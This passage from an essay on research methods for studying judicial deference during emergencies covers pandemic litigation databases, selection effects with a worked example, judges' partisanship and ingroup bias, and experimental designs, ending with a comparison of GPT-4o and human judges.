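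Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that theories of the all-powerful executive come from national security crises. A pandemic moves more slowly, the information about it is scattered, and the central government needs local governments to carry out its measures, so others have leverage over the central government. If that is right, their results don't carry over to an attack that develops within hours. An emergency caused by an AI system would fall in between, because it could move as fast as an attack, but the developer, not the government, would hold much of the information.

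Estimates of how often emergencies occur depend on what researchers count. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014, and that at least 125 national governments declared one over health concerns during COVID-19. In Lex-Atlas' *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023), which covers fewer than fifty countries in detail, 14 countries made no declaration, 19 made one under a statute and 5 under the constitution. Governments without a declaration still closed schools and shops, usually under ordinary health laws. A sample that includes only declared emergencies would leave those countries out, and their courts may behave differently because no emergency was formally declared.

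The University of Trento built the largest collection of pandemic judgments, with support from the World Health Organization. Iamiceli and Cafaggi (2023), in *The Courts and effective judicial protection during the Covid-19 pandemic*, drew on about 2,000 decisions from more than 80 countries. They report that early in the pandemic, with notable exceptions, courts were more active when governments had failed to act and more deferential when governments had acted promptly. The Indian and Brazilian orders fit that pattern.

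The Covid-19 Litigation Project's database can't be used to calculate reliable percentages, such as how often courts ruled against governments. Iamiceli and Cafaggi (2024) explain in *COVID-19 Litigation* that the editors chose cases that raised the main questions facing policymakers, with special attention to supreme courts, and sought neither completeness nor a representative sample. The project also accepts cases that users send in. If 30 percent of its rulings went against governments, that would mostly reflect which rulings its editors and contributors found interesting. The database is much more useful for comparing how courts in different countries, such as Slovenia and Colombia, answered the same question.

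In the United States, a team that included Michelle Mello of Stanford and Wendy Parmet of Northeastern University collected only the cases that challengers won, to learn how the reasoning in these rulings could limit health officials in future. Community Commons' *Judicial Decisions Constraining Public Health Powers During COVID-19* puts the number at 112, and Health Affairs (2024), which published the study, gives the period as March 2020 to March 2023. This count can't show how often officials lost. If courts decided 500 challenges, 112 defeats would be 22 percent, and if they decided 2,000, it would be under 6 percent. Mello says in Stanford's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* that victories for challengers were "relatively unusual". Consistent with this, an earlier review by Parmet and Khalik found that most state courts continued to read state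 health powers broadly.

Counts of rulings also give each one equal weight, so the Supreme Court's decision on the federal vaccine-or-test rule adds no more to the total than a county judge's order about masks in one school district.

### Measures that never reach judgment

Even a complete list of judgments can mislead, because governments and claimants influence which disputes judges decide. Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose officials issue 100 emergency measures. Forty are legally weak, and judges would strike down 80 percent of them. The other sixty are strong, and judges would strike down 10 percent. If every measure reached judgment, the number struck down would be:

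40 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.10 = 32 + 6 = 38

Now suppose that government lawyers recognize 20 of the weak measures and withdraw them before judgment. Judges rule on the remaining 80:

20 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.10 = 16 + 6 = 22, and 22 ÷ 80 = 27.5 percent

The share of cases the government loses has fallen by more than ten percentage points, although the judges have not become more deferential. Claimants can raise that share by not suing when they expect to lose.

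| What happens before judgment | Measures judged | Struck down | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every measure reaches judgment | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Government withdraws 20 weak measures | 80 | 22 | 27.5% |
| 20 measures expire, weak and strong in proportion | 80 | 30.4 | 38% |
| Nobody challenges 30 of the strong measures | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| Government withdraws 20 weak ones, and nobody challenges 30 strong ones | 50 | 19 | 38% |

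The same judges applying the same standards can thus appear to rule against the government in anywhere from about a quarter to half of cases. The rate stays the same when measures expire for reasons unrelated to their legal strength. In the last row the two distortions happen to cancel out, but a researcher who saw only the 50 judgments could not know this.

The fall from 38 to 27.5 percent is almost exactly as large as the wartime effect that Epstein and her colleagues found. A ten-point gap therefore doesn't prove that judges have changed, especially in cases about the emergency measures themselves. Governments often replace or abandon those measures, as the US government did with its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Selection doesn't necessarily explain the wartime result, because a war gives a government little reason to withdraw an ordinary criminal case.

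A researcher who knows how many measures the government withdrew can at least set limits on the number of defeats. In the example, counting all 20 withdrawn measures as defeats gives 42 out of 100, and counting them all as victories gives 22. The true figure, 38, lies between them. Earlier rulings can narrow the range, because a measure that a trial judge had already blocked before officials withdrew it was probably weak.

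The better method is to start from a list of measures instead of a list of judgments, and to record how each measure ended and what stage any lawsuit had reached. This would also capture measures that a government dropped because it expected to lose in court, which counts of rulings miss. Because of such withdrawals, a country with strong courts could have a low rate of government defeats. Researchers would still have to work out why officials withdrew each measure, and governments seldom admit that their lawyers advised them to.

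### The judges' party

Rulings can also depend on which president appointed the judge. *Free Exercise Partisanship* (Rothschild 2020) collected federal rulings on pandemic bans on religious gatherings. None of the judges appointed by Democratic presidents sided with the religious claimants, compared with 66 percent of Republican appointees. Among President Trump's appointees, the figure was 82 percent.

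Such a sharp split could come from the emergency or from an existing division. Heise and Sisk (2013) found no correlation between judges' ideology and the results of religious-freedom claims in federal courts from 1996 to 2005. Rothschild's data, which start in 2016, show that the division was growing before the virus appeared, so comparing 1996–2005 with 2020 alone could overstate the pandemic's effect. National Review reported his figures for religious cases unrelated to the pandemic, which allow a closer comparison.

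| Appointed by | Sided with religious claimants, other cases | Sided with religious claimants, pandemic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 10% | 0% |
| Republican presidents | 49% | 66% |
| Trump (included among the Republicans) | 72% | 82% |

The gap between the parties' appointees widened from 39 points in ordinary cases to 66 in pandemic cases. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, the average changed little. If each party's appointees had decided half of the cases, claimants would have won 29.5 percent of the ordinary ones and 33 percent of the pandemic ones. A researcher without data on party would therefore report that the emergency had barely affected judges.

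The two kinds of case are not fully comparable, because a ban on gathering in church raises different issues from a prisoner's request for a religious diet, for example. Claimants may also file where they expect a friendly judge. Still, the figures suggest that judges do not defer uniformly in emergencies. Liberal judges moved toward the government in wartime, while Republican appointees moved away from it in the worship cases, and the result at the Supreme Court changed when one justice replaced another. How judges respond seems to depend partly on whose freedom the measure restricts.

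Rothschild blames the partisanship partly on vague doctrine, which leaves judges room to follow their own sympathies. An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, reported in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), supports him indirectly. They gave sitting state judges and members of the public problems of statutory interpretation with politically charged facts. The public split along cultural lines, but judges with opposite outlooks mostly agreed. A precise statutory trigger may therefore reduce the influence of party, though judges answering a questionnaire have less at stake than judges deciding a national dispute.

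### Judges near terrorist attacks

To isolate a judge's effect on rulings, researchers need cases assigned to judges at random. In *Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism* (2011), the economists Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman examined disputes between Arabs and Jews in Israeli small claims courts from 2000 to 2004, during the second Palestinian uprising. The courts assigned cases in an effectively random way, so Arab and Jewish judges received similar claims. A claim was about 18 percentage points more likely to succeed when the judge had the same ethnicity as the person suing.

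Judges favored their own group more when there had been more terrorism near the court in the previous year. Because neither the judges nor the litigants chose where attacks happened, this is better evidence that violence affects judges than any comparison of war with peace. It supports Cole's suspicion that judges react to a crisis much as other people do. But the cases were private disputes over modest sums, so they don't show that the same judges would defer more to the army or the security services.

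In *Courts after Conflict*, Shayo and Zussman (2014) studied rulings from 2007 to 2010, after the violence had fallen, and found no decline in the bias. They reported only a weak link between the bias and the earlier violence in each area. The published version, *Conflict and the persistence of ethnic bias* (Shayo and Zussman, 2017), describes a continuing positive association between the two. It also concludes that particular judges' experience of the violence does not explain why the bias persisted.

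### When is an emergency over?

That result complicates every study that compares an emergency with the period after it. If judges are still affected years later, the later period is not a normal baseline, and the comparison makes the emergency's effect look too small.

Other evidence suggests that the effect can fade quickly. Levey (2013) examined the Supreme Court's terms from 1994 to 2004 and found that it became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after September 11, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. The war in Afghanistan continued until 2021. If a study counted all twenty years as wartime, and the Court had been ten points harder on claimants in two of them and unchanged in the rest, the average effect would be one point, and the researcher would probably conclude that the Court had not changed.

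Official dates don't help much in deciding when an emergency ended, since the one President Carter declared over the Iranian hostages is still legally in force. Epstein and her colleagues dated each case by when the Court heard argument, which is clear and easy to check. Under that rule *Duncan* is a peacetime case, although the government was defending what it had done during the war. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing several end dates and reporting whether the answer changes. A better measure would track the danger itself, for example through hospital admissions or attacks near the court, because the danger can rise again after officials declare the emergency over.

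### Dangers without precedents

None of these samples includes a catastrophe on the scale that governments fear most, such as a nuclear attack or a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19. A court's behavior may change abruptly when the danger is a thousand times greater, so researchers have to use other methods rather than add more ordinary emergencies to a database.

The oldest method is to compare a few cases closely. Tyler does this with American history and finds that rulings against the government often came as the emergency was ending or after it was over. Other scholars have compared European and American rulings on church closures and found that courts in both places deferred at first and became stricter later. Close comparison can show that something is possible. For example, two judges in Honolulu ruled against the government in 1944, which shows that courts can be willing to do so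 during a war. The Israeli statistics can't show that. Close comparison can also establish a cause when the documents survive, as they did for the rewritten footnote in *Korematsu*. It can't measure how often such things happen, and scholars tend to choose memorable cases.

Experiments can isolate a single cause. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a lawsuit to 167 federal magistrate judges and told each group of judges a different outcome of the appeal. When asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand, judges tended to choose the one they had been told. This hindsight bias is a risk for any court that reviews a precaution when it already knows whether the disaster happened, such as the Strasbourg judges who ruled after the London bombings.

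The same three researchers later tested whether judges read a statute differently when the defendant seems dangerous. In *Heart versus Head* (2015), they asked judges whether a man who had put a false visa in a genuine passport was guilty of forgery. Some judges read that he had come to earn money for a sick child, and others that a drug cartel had sent him. Judges in the second group were more likely to find forgery, although the legal question was the same. Fear may therefore influence deference on legal questions more than the doctrines assume.

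Researchers could adapt this design to catastrophes. Judges would read the same emergency order, the same statute and the same evidence, but half would learn that officials feared a hundred deaths and the other half a million. If the second group upheld the order more often, the number of deaths would be the cause. Detecting a modest effect takes many judges, though. A common rule for the number needed in each group is:

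n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average share of judges who uphold the order and d is the difference to detect. If 50 percent uphold it in one group and 40 percent in the other, then p is 0.45, d is 0.10, and n is about 400. The experiment would need about 800 judges, but the United States has only about 700 full-time federal trial judgeships. Giving each judge several orders would reduce the number needed, but judges might then guess what the experiment was about. They would also know that nobody would die if they were wrong, whereas Judge Greenberg found the risk of deaths the hardest part of a real catastrophe.

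Simulated hearings are closer to real conditions. Lawyers would argue before a real judge against a deadline, with engineers as witnesses and a file of mock classified evidence. The organizers could plant an error, such as a forged log or a claim that an agency had already disproved, to see whether the court finds it. They would know from the start whether the government's account was true, which may take decades to learn after a real emergency, as with General DeWitt's report. They could also run the same file with and without a special advocate and compare how often courts caught the error in each version.

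The main limit on simulations is their cost, which keeps samples small. If 14 of 20 simulated courts found the planted error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 86 percent. Simulations are more reliable for finding practical failures, such as an expert who has no clearance or a judge who can't open the log files, because one failure is enough to reveal the problem. Another limit is that participants know it is an exercise, and an official who wanted to mislead a real court would try harder than one playing the part.

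Researchers could run hundreds of hearings cheaply with language models as judges, but there is evidence that the models make poor substitutes. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges an appeal from an international war crimes case, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). The model followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the human judges did roughly the opposite. Newer models may behave differently, but researchers would first have to compare them with human judges on the same file, so they would still need to recruit judges.
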